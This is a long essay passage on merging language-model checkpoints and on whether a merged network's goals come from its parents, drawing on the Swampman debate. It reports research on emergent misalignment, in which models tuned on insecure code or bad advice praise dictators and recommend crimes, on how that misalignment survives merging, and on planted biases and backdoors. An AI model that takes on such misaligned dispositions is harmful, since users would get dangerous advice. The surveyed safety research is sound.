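Developers can test merges without using them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of many ways to average checkpoints from late in a single run. An equal average of 13 checkpoints ranked best overall, but the developers kept a single unmerged checkpoint as their main base model and published the merging results for transparency.

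These developers judge their merges mainly by benchmark scores, which measure how often a network succeeds at a task. Such scores are of limited use for attributing goals, because an investigator can't tell from them what training rewarded when success at the task conflicted with something else, such as following a user's instructions. To find that out, the investigator needs the reward rules and examples of how they applied to such conflicts.

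### A merge that equals joint training

A complete understanding of the weights can't replace a record of the network's history, because two different histories can produce exactly the same network. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves this for full-batch gradient descent, a simple training method that calculates the slope of the loss over the whole dataset before each step.

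Write g₁ and g₂ for the slopes (gradients) of two tasks' losses at the base model W₀, and η for the step size. One step of training on the first task gives W₀ − ηg₁, so the first parent's task vector is −ηg₁. The second parent's is −ηg₂. Adding both to the base model with scaling number s gives:

W = W₀ + s(−ηg₁ − ηg₂) = W₀ − sη(g₁ + g₂)

Suppose a developer instead trains one network on both tasks together, by lowering the sum of the two losses. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one step of size sη from W₀ gives exactly the same weights as the merge. The proof works for any number of tasks. With two parents and s = ½, the merge is their equal average, which matches one step of joint training with step size η/2.

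For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ that starts at 0. The first task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², with gradient θ − 1, and the second task's loss is (θ + 2)², with gradient 2(θ + 2). At the start, the gradients are −1 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the first parent's weight to 0.1 and the second's to −0.4, so adding their task vectors gives −0.3. One step of joint training uses the summed gradient, 3, and also moves the weight to −0.3.

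The two routes give different results after a second step. The first parent uses its gradient at 0.1 and moves to 0.19, and the second uses its gradient at −0.4 and moves to −0.72, so the merge is 0.19 − 0.72 = −0.53. Joint training uses both gradients at −0.3, where they are −1.3 and 3.4 and sum to 2.1, so it moves to −0.3 − 0.1 × 2.1 = −0.51.

The difference arises because neither parent's second step takes account of the other parent's first step. For two tasks with s = 1, and writing H₁ and H₂ for how sharply each loss curves, the difference after two steps is approximately:

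merge − joint training = −η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

In the example, H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 2, so this is −0.01 × (1 × 4 + 2 × (−1)) = −0.02. The formula is exact here because the losses are quadratic. Since the gap depends on the square of the step size, halving the step size to 0.05 reduces it to 0.005. (The theorem as Zhou and colleagues state it has a plus sign in front of the correction, which would put the merge at −0.49. The last line of their proof has the minus sign, which is correct.)

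The term H₁g₂ is the change that the second task's first step makes to the first task's next gradient. Only joint training can respond to this change, so for this simple kind of training, the formula measures what is missing when neither parent's record covers the combination. Nothing is missing after one step, because even joint training has not yet had any feedback on the combined weights.

Two networks can also end up equal by luck. If training in the example continues until the weights stop changing, the parents reach 1 and −2, which add up to −1, and joint training also ends at −1. But if the second task's loss were lowest at −3 instead of −2, the merge would end at −2 and joint training at about −1.67.

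Ordinary training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It takes many steps on small batches of data, and Crisostomi notes that the noise, momentum and adaptive step sizes of common methods break the cancellations in the proof. Adam, one of these methods, can break the equality at the first step. It divides each gradient by an estimate of the gradient's size, so its first step moves every weight by about the full step size, whether the gradient is large or small. In the example, the parents would move to 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0, while joint training would give −0.1.

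The theorem may still be a rough guide to short fine-tuning runs. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues found that merging parents after one pass through their data worked about as well as merging fully trained parents. The gradients from the first five passes also had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to those of the first pass, where 1 would mean the same direction. But similar accuracy doesn't imply identical weights, so exact matches between merges and jointly trained networks are probably rare outside simple cases.

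### Replies to Swampman when both networks have learned

The merge (M) and the jointly trained network at −0.3 (J) differ only in their pasts, as Swampman and Davidson do. Some philosophers deny that Swampman can think or act, mostly for reasons that concern his complete lack of relevant history. M does have a history of learning, so these reasons may not apply to it.

One reason is that Swampman resembles other people only by accident. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014, first published in 1996) relies on the idea of a real kind, a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying some of them reliably teaches us about others. Humans form a real kind, largely because new genes are copies of old ones. Swampman shares a real kind with Davidson, because they have the same inner structure, but not with the rest of humanity. Nothing therefore sets a standard for his organs. Millikan argues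 that if his brain would make good soup, then making soup is as much its function as thinking.

This argument gives no reason to distinguish M from J. They share a base model, and their weights agree because the same two gradients went into both, not by coincidence. Anything researchers learn about J's behaviour therefore also holds for M.

Papineau (2022) argues in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* that investigation has shown that representation depends on a history of selection, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. On this view, Swampman, an imaginary creature without that history, is no more a counterexample than an imaginary liquid that looks like water. But Papineau accepts that this reply works only because Swampman is imaginary. If the world contained many such creatures, not all representing systems would share a history of selection.

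Merged networks are real and common, so nobody can dismiss them as imaginary or rare. They are compatible with the general claim that representation requires a history of selection or learning, because the networks they were merged from have one. But they give a reason to doubt the narrower claim that a system must have gone through the learning itself.

Papineau also discusses the philosopher Peter Schulte's objection that being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas Swampman's behaviour depends on his present structure and not on any history. The objection is just as strong for M and J, whose identical weights explain their identical behaviour. Papineau answers that history makes representation a single natural kind, even if it adds little to explanations of how representation works today. Someone who wants to know what a merged network will do could accept this answer and still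 need history only as evidence.

Other replies use history to determine what a thought is about. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares the brain to a machine that takes a mould of an object, such as a hat, and casts a small plastic model of it. The model represents that particular hat because that hat shaped it. Nothing shaped Swampman's brain in this way, so his beliefs and desires can't be true or false about anything, although observers may find it useful to treat them as if they could. For M and J, the training data corresponds to the hat, and exactly the same data shaped both. The comparison becomes less clear after longer separate training, when a circuit in a merged network may resemble a composite photograph of two people, which arguably portrays both or neither.

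Millikan argues for a similar conclusion by considering which situations count as normal for using a concept. Swampman might call a mechanical rabbit a rabbit, but this is a mistake only if a history determines those normal conditions. Suppose one of M's parents trained on medical questions and the other on programming problems, while J trained on both sets. If no example combined medicine with programming, J's history is no better than M's for determining what is normal for a request that combines them.

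Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, agrees that content requires a history but thinks a very short one is enough. When Swampman waves at a fly and follows it with his eyes, feedback from the fly immediately starts to sustain the brain structures involved. Because those structures now persist for a reason, his state is about the fly. He acquires other thoughts the same way, one at a time.

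This route is mostly unavailable to a merged network in use, because its weights are fixed and feedback can't sustain anything in them. M already has a history, so it doesn't need this route. But Lalor's idea suggests that the difference between M and J would matter less over time. If developers gave both networks exactly the same further training, the two would stay identical, and their pasts would soon differ in only one step among thousands.

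Butlin accepts that a swampman "would not immediately be an agent", because its behaviour doesn't come from past learning. The same would be true of a network whose randomly generated weights happened to equal J's, but it is hard to say this of M. If both tasks used reinforcement learning, the same information about later rewards shaped M and J, and the only difference is whether someone added the gradients before or after taking the step. A workable account has to let a copy of J on another machine inherit J's goals, even though the copy never went through any learning itself, so a critic can't rule out M on the grounds that it didn't either. M and J should get the same verdict, though neither would be much of an agent, because one step teaches a network very little.

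*What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond 2023) defends such stories differently. It treats Swampman as an illustration of scientific reasoning, not an example of a scientific kind, and compares this use of the story to common types of experiment. We can imagine removing a creature's history and then ask whether an explanation of its behaviour still works. M and J allow a similar test without the fantasy, and any explanation that cites only their weights works equally well for both.

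So none of the replies to Swampman gives a good reason to treat M differently from J after one training step. This is less clear after two steps, because the second update in joint training depends on the combined weights, while the parents' updates do not.

### From averaging at every step to averaging once

Almost all large models come from a process that resembles merging. In ordinary distributed training, many processors hold the same weights, and each calculates a gradient from different examples. The processors average their gradients, and every copy takes the same step. With plain gradient descent, the result would be the same if each processor took its own step and they then averaged the weights, for the reason given in the proof above. An ordinary training run can therefore amount to a long series of one-step merges, yet nobody would say that a model trained on a thousand processors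 has a thousand histories.

Sending gradients between processors at every step is slow, especially when the processors are in different buildings. Local methods therefore let each group of processors train alone for a while before combining the results. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group typically takes hundreds of steps on its own share of the data. The method then averages the groups' weight changes, updates a shared model with the average, and sends that model to every group before the next round. In a model soup, the parent models train separately to the end, and developers average their weights only once.

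The example with one weight shows how these schedules are related. Suppose each task gets four steps of size 0.1 in total, and the developers add the task vectors to the shared model at different intervals:

| Separate steps before each merge | Number of merges | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as joint training) | 4 | −0.760 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.769 |
| 4 (a single merge at the end) | 1 | −0.837 |

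The result gradually moves further from joint training as merges become rarer, with no abrupt change at any particular interval. Zhou and colleagues describe similar experiments, which varied the interval by repeatedly fine-tuning parents for a short time and merging them into a new base model. With the same total fine-tuning, more frequent merging consistently improved performance across the tasks.

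One way to decide where one history becomes two is to measure how much of the training took place without feedback on the combined weights. If a DiLoCo run lasts 100,000 steps and averages the weights every 500, training continues from every average except the last and can correct problems the averaging caused. Only the final 500 steps, or 0.5% of the run, go into an average that receives no further training. If developers merge two finished models once and then stop, the figure is 100% of the fine-tuning, although the parents' shared pretraining still counts as common history.

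The parents' objectives matter as well as the length of their separate training. Groups in a DiLoCo run normally share an objective and have similar data, so even a long separate stretch pushes them in roughly the same direction. The same is true of a soup of models fine-tuned for one task. But if one parent's training rewarded passing tests and the other's rewarded clear code, even short separate runs would give an investigator two objectives to consider. It therefore seems reasonable to speak of two histories when the parents had different objectives and little or no training followed the merge.

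This leaves many intermediate cases without a definite answer, but so do distinctions in biology. Two populations of animals may interbreed in every generation, then only occasionally, and eventually not at all. There may be no exact date when one species became two, but the two are distinct today. Similarly, ordinary distributed training and a single merge of finished models can differ in important ways even if no particular number of separate steps divides them.

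The lack of a sharp line causes no trouble for people who use history as evidence, because evidence can be stronger or weaker. The less feedback there was on the combined weights, the less an investigator should rely on training records to predict how the merge behaves. The lack of a line also causes little trouble for Butlin's claim that systems become agents gradually. It is harder to reconcile with the view that a network with one history has a single combined goal, while a network with two histories has two separate goals. On that view, the number of goals would have to change somewhere along the series, although neighbouring cases differ by only one training step. A defender of the view could accept that some intermediate networks have no definite number of goals, but would then have to explain how to judge those networks' behaviour.

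A record can leave open how many histories a model has and list the facts that the answer depends on. It can be a family tree in which each checkpoint is a point, each training run is a line between points, and each merge is a point where lines meet. For each merge, the tree should show the last checkpoint the parents shared, how many steps each parent was then trained separately and on what objective, and how many steps the merged model was trained afterwards.

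## Measuring what each parent contributed

A family tree of training runs shows what went into a merge, but not how much of each parent's behaviour came through. To find that out, investigators have to experiment on the networks, and four comparisons are useful:

1. Test the base model, each parent and the merge on the same questions.
2. Change the mixing weights and repeat the tests.
3. Remove one parent from the merge, or replace it with another network.
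4. Compare the merge with a single network trained on both parents' data, where one exists.

### Testing each network separately

A useful first step is to check that the parents match their labels. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) examined a random sample of 80 public adapters. Only 7.5% passed two basic checks, which were that the adapter had exactly the right version of the base model and that it changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Including it in a merge raised the apparent loss in school-level mathematics performance from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points, so an investigator who skipped the check would have wrongly blamed merging for the extra loss.

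Testing each parent alone shows whether a merged model's weakness came from merging or was already present in a parent. None of the four sound adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged improved the mathematics score by itself, so a merge that matched the base model's 70.7% had lost nothing on that test. Testing the base model matters too, because something it already did should not be attributed to either parent's fine-tuning.

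Researchers should not judge a merged model on the same questions they used to choose its mixing weights. In a search over mixing weights, Aharon and colleagues found that subtracting half of the mathematics adapter raised the score on a small set of questions by 8.5 points. On the full tests, this setting did not score higher than adding all four adapters at half strength.

### Changing the mixing weight

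Varying the mixing weights shows how a behaviour changes as one parent's share grows. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers mixed instruction-following models with their base models. As the base model's share rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one Qwen model. This suggests that pretraining supplied the knowledge, which both networks have, and later training supplied the restraint.

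A sweep can't always separate the parents' effects. When the mixing weights add up to 1, raising A's share lowers B's, so a behaviour that grows with A's share might come from A, or B might have been suppressing it. Task arithmetic avoids this problem if each task vector has its own scaling factor, because an investigator can then vary A while holding B fixed.

### Removing or replacing a parent

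"Removing" a parent from a weighted average can mean giving its share to the remaining parents or to the base model. The toy merge (3, 3) is ⅔ of parent A, (4, 2), plus ⅓ of parent B, (1, 5). Giving B's share to A leaves A itself, (4, 2), while giving it to the base model, (2, 1), produces about (3.33, 1.67). Using the base model is usually better for measuring B's contribution, because it keeps A's task vector at the same strength.

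In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about successive stages of training. They define a stage's effect as the finished model's score minus the score it would have had without that stage's updates. This is hard to calculate because every later step starts from weights that the stage helped to produce, so they estimate the effect from a detailed log of the training run and check some estimates by retraining without the stage. The correlation between the estimated effects and those found by retraining was 0.86 to 0.98 across three stages for a model that detects toxic comments, and 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of celebrity photographs.

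Removing a parent from a merge is easier than removing a stage of training. The parents trained separately, so removing B leaves A's task vector unchanged, and one subtraction gives the exact network to test. One still has to estimate the effect of a stage within A's training, with a method like that of Zhang and colleagues. To a first approximation, one could multiply the stage's effect on A's weights by A's mixing weight, then work out how that change affects the merge's score.

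But removing parents one at a time is misleading when either parent alone would be enough to produce the behaviour. In the table below, a score of 1 means the behaviour is present, and each parent has the same strength alone as in the merge.

| Case | Base | A only | B only | Both | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Shapley values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
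| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |

The last column shows each parent's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average amount a parent adds to the score over every order in which the parents could join. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the ingredients of a model soup. The values always add up to the whole score, but *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that they can't detect redundancy, since two identical models get half the credit each. In the table, two parents that are both indispensable also get half each, so an investigator should report all four scores and not just a share of credit.

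If A's behaviour fades when A is merged with B, B's training might have counteracted it, or any change of the same size might have weakened it. As a further control, researchers can replace B's task vector with random changes of equal size, which helps distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing a merge with joint training

In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two parent agents from Qwen3-8B on everyday tasks in simulated apps, one on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. A third agent trained on both sets. On 168 new tasks, the parents, their merges and the jointly trained agent all completed 12–16%, compared with 6.6% for the base model. None of the differences among the trained agents was statistically significant.

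This suggests that merging reduced performance very little on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of what each parent contributed, because either parent alone did about as well as the merged model. The test was also too small to detect modest differences.

The four comparisons each measure how often a behaviour occurs, so none of them identifies a goal. If removing parent A makes a merged coding model fail its tests, A's training helped the model pass them. Investigators would still have to repeat the comparisons with faulty tests to learn whether the model aims to pass tests or to do what the user asked.

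### Emergent misalignment

The most informative merging experiments for this question concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model started praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

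*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance did not predict this result. Its partial explanation is that models can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

Nadaf examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning to find the source of the general behaviour. The model already had a group of internal patterns that differed between reckless and careful speakers, and these patterns overlapped across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Strengthening them in the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

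A base model can therefore score zero for a behaviour and still supply much of the mechanism that produces it. When two parents both show a behaviour that neither was trained for, their shared training may partly explain it, which matters when deciding where the merged model's behaviours came from.

### Merging misaligned parents

Zhou and Rodolà tested how merging affects emergent misalignment. They used four published adapters for either Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter was trained to give harmful advice in its own field, but it also gave harmful answers to general questions, which it had not been trained to do.

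The researchers compared the two using matching sets of eight questions. For example, a general question about the model's one wish became a question about its wish in a hospital. A judge model rated the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers with a low enough alignment rating as misaligned. They wrote the financial questions themselves, so they recommend treating the medical results as the primary evidence.

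They measured how much of a behaviour remained as its retention. The floor is the score that the base model gets without any adapter:

retention = (merge's score − floor) / (parent's score − floor)

For example, suppose a parent scores 90% on a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50%, and the merge scores 74%. Dividing 74 by 90 would suggest that 82% of the ability survived. Subtracting the guessing score from both numbers first gives 24/40, or 60%. This correction made no difference for misalignment, where the base models scored zero, but it mattered for a classification task in their other experiment.

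When both parents were misaligned, most of the broad misalignment survived. When the second parent was a harmless adapter, it soon disappeared:

| Base model and partner | Partner's mixing weight 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
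| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% or less |

Across all the mixing weights tested, retention with a misaligned partner was 83–96%. These figures compare the merge with the weighted average of the parents' rates, so 100% would mean that each parent contributed in proportion to its share. The figures for a harmless partner compare the merge with the original misaligned parent. A proportional contribution would therefore leave half of the behaviour in an equal mix, but almost none remained.

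Whether a parent is redundant can therefore depend on its strength. Either misaligned adapter is enough to produce the behaviour at full strength. At half strength, the medical adapter produces almost none of it when merged with a harmless partner, but two misaligned adapters together produce nearly as much as the average of their full-strength results. Testing the parents only at full strength would miss this.

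### Broad misalignment fades before the trained harm

Merging with a harmless partner usually made the broad misalignment fade faster than the narrow harm that training had targeted. In the medical Qwen model, when the partner's mixing weight was 0.4, 10% of the broad behaviour remained, compared with 37% of the narrow behaviour. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons, and never significant in the opposite direction. Two more harmless partners, trained on mathematics and document retrieval, gave the same pattern on Llama.

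If a parent gives harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical questions, then with the retention figures above, the merge would give them to 3% of general questions and about 22% of medical ones. An auditor who asked only general questions might conclude that merging had made the model safe, even though it still gave harmful medical advice fairly often. Auditors should therefore test the narrow behaviour each parent learned as well as its broader effects.

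One possible explanation was that the broad behaviour depended on many small weight changes that merging overwhelmed. Zhou and Rodolà tested this by deleting parts of the adapters. Keeping the largest quarter of the weight changes in the medical Qwen adapter preserved 74% of the broad behaviour and 86% of the narrow behaviour, but keeping a random quarter preserved neither. When they kept random subsets of various sizes, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad behaviour in all 30 cases. This suggests that an adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, so more of it survives when parts of the adapter are deleted.

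The merge rule also affected the results. The TIES method discards small weight changes. Where the parents' remaining changes have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total magnitude. With a partner's mixing weight of 0.1, TIES preserved 48% of the broad behaviour in the Qwen model, compared with 85% for a simple weighted merge.

In most of these experiments, the researchers scaled the partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned adapter's. When they skipped this step, the mathematics partner gave the same pattern, but a retrieval adapter that strongly promoted aligned answers removed both kinds of harm even at a mixing weight of 0.1. Behaviours therefore do not fade in the same order in every merge.

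Caution is also warranted because the experiments merged only adapters, not full sets of weights, and the ratings came mainly from a judge model. A second judge model agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as did one person who rated 62 answers (0.80). But the human check was small, and the judge models may share a bias.

### An ability that merging did not reproduce

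Zhou and Rodolà's other experiment used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent had learned to classify this activity, and the other had learned to answer questions about system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. A third oracle had trained on both tasks. The experiment tested whether the oracles could do something they hadn't trained for, which was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

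In the Qwen3-8B version, neither parent found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words, but 84% of the oracle's trained classification ability after the floor correction.

The researchers then asked how closely any weighted combination of the parents' changes could match the change made by joint training. For example, suppose a model has three weights, the parents' task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training changes the weights by (1, 1, 2). No scaling of the parents changes the third weight, so the closest possible merge is (1, 1, 0), which captures 2/6, or one third, of the squared length of the joint change. In the oracles, the best combination captured 37% of the squared length for Qwen3-8B and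 30% for Gemma-2-9B.

With only the missing part added, the base model found no secret words. But gradually adding that part to the best combination of the parents raised accuracy almost steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The joint oracle's extra ability therefore depended on both the missing part and the combination of the parents.

This geometry doesn't show that joint training is generally better. McClendon's two agents also had nearly perpendicular task vectors, yet their merges scored about the same as joint training. The oracles' classification ability also survived fairly well. The outcome depends on whether the behaviour relies on the unreachable part, which only a behavioural test can establish.

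Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across four subjects produced more broad misalignment than one would predict by adding separate weight changes together and accounting for the variety of the data. Seeing several kinds of bad advice during one training run may give a model stronger evidence about the kind of speaker it should imitate. If so, predictions based on separate training records could underestimate the effect of joint training, and a jointly trained model would still need to be tested.

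### Whether misaligned models share components

Misaligned models might combine well because their training changed the same parts of the network. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that different misaligned models represent misalignment similarly. Their post of the same title reports that a pattern extracted from one model could reduce misaligned behaviour in others trained on different data. But a very small adapter learned a pattern with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main one, so there is more than one such pattern.

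Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, then looked for components that the resulting models shared. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each model, they ranked 368 heads by how far transplanting each one into the base model moved the base model's internal activity towards misalignment.

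Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the top fives had been random and independent, the expected number of heads common to all three would have been about 0.001. But they were not fully independent, because all the rankings used answers the medical model had written.

Replacing each model's top five heads with the base model's versions reduced misaligned answers:

| Training data | Original model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
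|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, the swapped outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in different models, though they may not perform the same calculations.

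This could explain why two misaligned parents reinforce each other when merged, but Haseeb and Tahir did not test merges. Their main tests used only nine questions and one small base model. Replacing the heads also left a good deal of misalignment, especially in the medical model. An investigator could test the explanation by replacing the same heads in a merged model.

A simpler check compares weight changes directly. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* finds a direction in the weights for a trait by fine-tuning one model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Suppose this direction in the toy network were (0, 1). With mixing weights of ⅔ and ⅓, A's task vector (2, 1) would move the merge ⅔ of a unit along it, and B's task vector (−1, 4) would move it 4/3 units. These add up to the 2 units along that direction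 between the base model, (2, 1), and the merge, (3, 3). Weight changes always add up in a simple merge, but their effects on behaviour may not, as the sharp drop with a harmless partner showed.

### Merges with planted objectives

The best test of a method for attributing goals would use parents whose goals were planted by researchers, who would then know the right answer. No published experiment appears to have merged two parents with different planted goals. In the closest work, researchers planted simpler behaviours.

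In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different bias when answering medical questions. One favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients. They then merged the biased models back towards the base model to make them more realistic.

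In one model with the age bias, reducing the biased parent's mixing weight from 1 to 0.8 had no clear effect on the bias. At 0.6 and below, the bias fell under the level the researchers required. They also tested matching cases without the patient detail that triggered the bias, which helped show that the model was responding to that detail rather than preferring one kind of answer.

These tests show how a known disposition fades, but a biased choice is weak evidence of a goal. A model that picks the lower dose in a multiple-choice question might have learned only to associate a description with an answer. If it had the goal of keeping doses low, we would expect it to try other ways of doing so when its usual method was unavailable.

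Research on backdoors has a similar limitation. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), a merge of a clean parent and a backdoored one showed both parents' behaviours. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), by contrast, proposes averaging a backdoored model with several others to weaken the backdoor. The two papers are compatible because the effect of merging can depend on the number of parents and each one's share.

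The parents in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) come closer to conflicting. Both are versions of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, but one was trained to classify harmful requests and the other to refuse them, so their training calls for different responses to the same harmful request. The researchers merged the two by four methods and tested the merged models on classification, resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests.

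The same design could test for goals if the parents were agents. For example, researchers could train one agent to buy the cheapest suitable item and another to get the fastest delivery, then merge them and train a third agent on both objectives. They would need tasks where the cheapest item arrives late, and tasks where an obstacle blocks the usual way of saving money or time. If the merged agent kept finding new ways to save money even when this delayed delivery, and stopped doing so when the researchers removed the first parent, they would have evidence that the merged agent had the goal of saving money and got it from that parent.

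## Deciding whose history sets the goals

Experiments can show that a merged agent buys cheap goods because of parent A. They can't show that buying cheaply is its goal in the historical sense, because that also depends on which ancestors' histories count. There are six candidate rules:

- Dominant parent: the goals come from the parent with the most influence on the merge.
- Shared base: they come from the base model, which usually had the longest training.
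- Trait by trait: each trait keeps the function it had in the parent that supplied it.
- Joint: the histories of all the parents set the goals together.
- Maker's purpose: the merge is for whatever the person who made it wanted.
- No ancestor: no earlier network's history gives the merge a goal.

### Same, compatible and opposed outcomes

Three hypothetical merges help to test these rules. In each, developers used reinforcement learning to train parent A to search online shops and pay the lowest price for a suitable item. Parent B differs:

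- Same outcome: B also learned to pay the lowest price, but for electronics, while A's training covered groceries.
- Compatible outcomes: B learned to keep accurate records of purchases.
- Opposed outcomes: a retailer trained B, on the same requests as A, to make shoppers pay as much as possible.

Most real objectives fall between these cases. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measure the conflict between two objectives as the share of answer pairs that they rank in opposite order. In data labelled by people, helpfulness conflicted with correctness on 3% of pairs, with complexity on 20% and with brevity on 77%. This measure is only a guide, because two unrelated objectives would conflict on about half of all pairs even if one answer could satisfy both completely. In a second dataset, labelled by an AI model, three objectives conflicted with helpfulness on only 16–19%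 of pairs, yet no trained model improved on both helpfulness and the other objective. Long and repetitive answers seem to explain much of that failure.

### Experiments with conflicting rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started several reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained network, each with a different reward, and averaged the resulting weights. They compared these merges with joint training, in which a single run uses a weighted sum of the rewards. Their working hypothesis was that, for each reward R, a merge scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parents' scores:

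R(a₁W₁ + a₂W₂) ≥ a₁R(W₁) + a₂R(W₂)

In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters learned to summarise news. One reward measured how complete a summary was, and the other measured how faithful it was to the article. The merges met the condition and came close to joint training. The researchers compared the full range of merges and jointly trained models by measuring the area between each curve of scores and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for joint training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for joint training, and on image captions it was 0.140 for both.

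Simulated walking robots gave similar results. One parent's reward was its speed, and the other's was its speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. Merges again scored above the parents' average, though joint training with half the penalty did slightly better.

These rewards conflict only in part, since a summary can be both complete and faithful. Merging did worse, and scored lower than joint training, when Rame and colleagues combined two rewards for attractive images with a third for images that a filter classified as safe. They suspect this is because the filter flagged low-quality images less often, so the safety reward conflicted with the other two.

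Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, trained a separate parent for each, using pairs of ready-made answers and adjusting the model towards the preferred one. They also trained parents on filtered data. For each pair, they calculated how strongly each value favoured the chosen answer, giving two gaps, d₁ and d₂, on comparable scales. The pair's consistency is:

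(d₁ + d₂) / (√2 × √(d₁² + d₂²))

Gaps of 1 and 1 give a consistency of 1, while gaps of 2 and −1 give about 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 therefore removes nearly all pairs on which the two values disagree.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Parent trained for helpfulness | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Parent trained for harmlessness | −1.619 | 1.115 |
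| Merge of these parents | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness parent, filtered data | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness parent, filtered data | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Merge of the filtered parents | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Without filtering, training each parent for one score lowered the other, but their merge beat the base model on both. It also did much better than a weighted average of the parents' scores. To reach 1.624 for helpfulness, that average would need 81% of the helpful parent, which would put its harmlessness at about −1.87. But the result depends on which parents are merged. When Xu and colleagues added a third parent trained for honesty, the plain merge scored −1.381 for harmlessness, well below the base model.

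Filtering also changes whose history counts, because once the conflicting pairs are gone, both parents have learned to prefer answers that are helpful and harmless. They are then closer to parents trained for the same outcome. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) similarly reduces the difference between parents by training each one on a mixture of domains that favours one domain.

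Merging can also fail when the parents' objectives hardly conflict, so a poor merge is not evidence that the parents had opposed goals. In *LEMUR* (2026), two simulated teachers scored a running robot on the same two parts of its reward, one weighting them 0.6 to 0.4 and the other 0.4 to 0.6. The policies trained for each teacher started from the same network weights, but averaging them gave no adequate compromise, probably because they had moved too far apart. Rame and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their walker before they gave it different rewards.

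A high score is also not evidence that a network has a goal. On Butlin's account, the training that Xu and colleagues used would not give a model goals, because the answers were supplied in advance and the model's outputs never affected what it saw next. The walking robots are a clearer example of merged parents with goals.

### One parent or the base model

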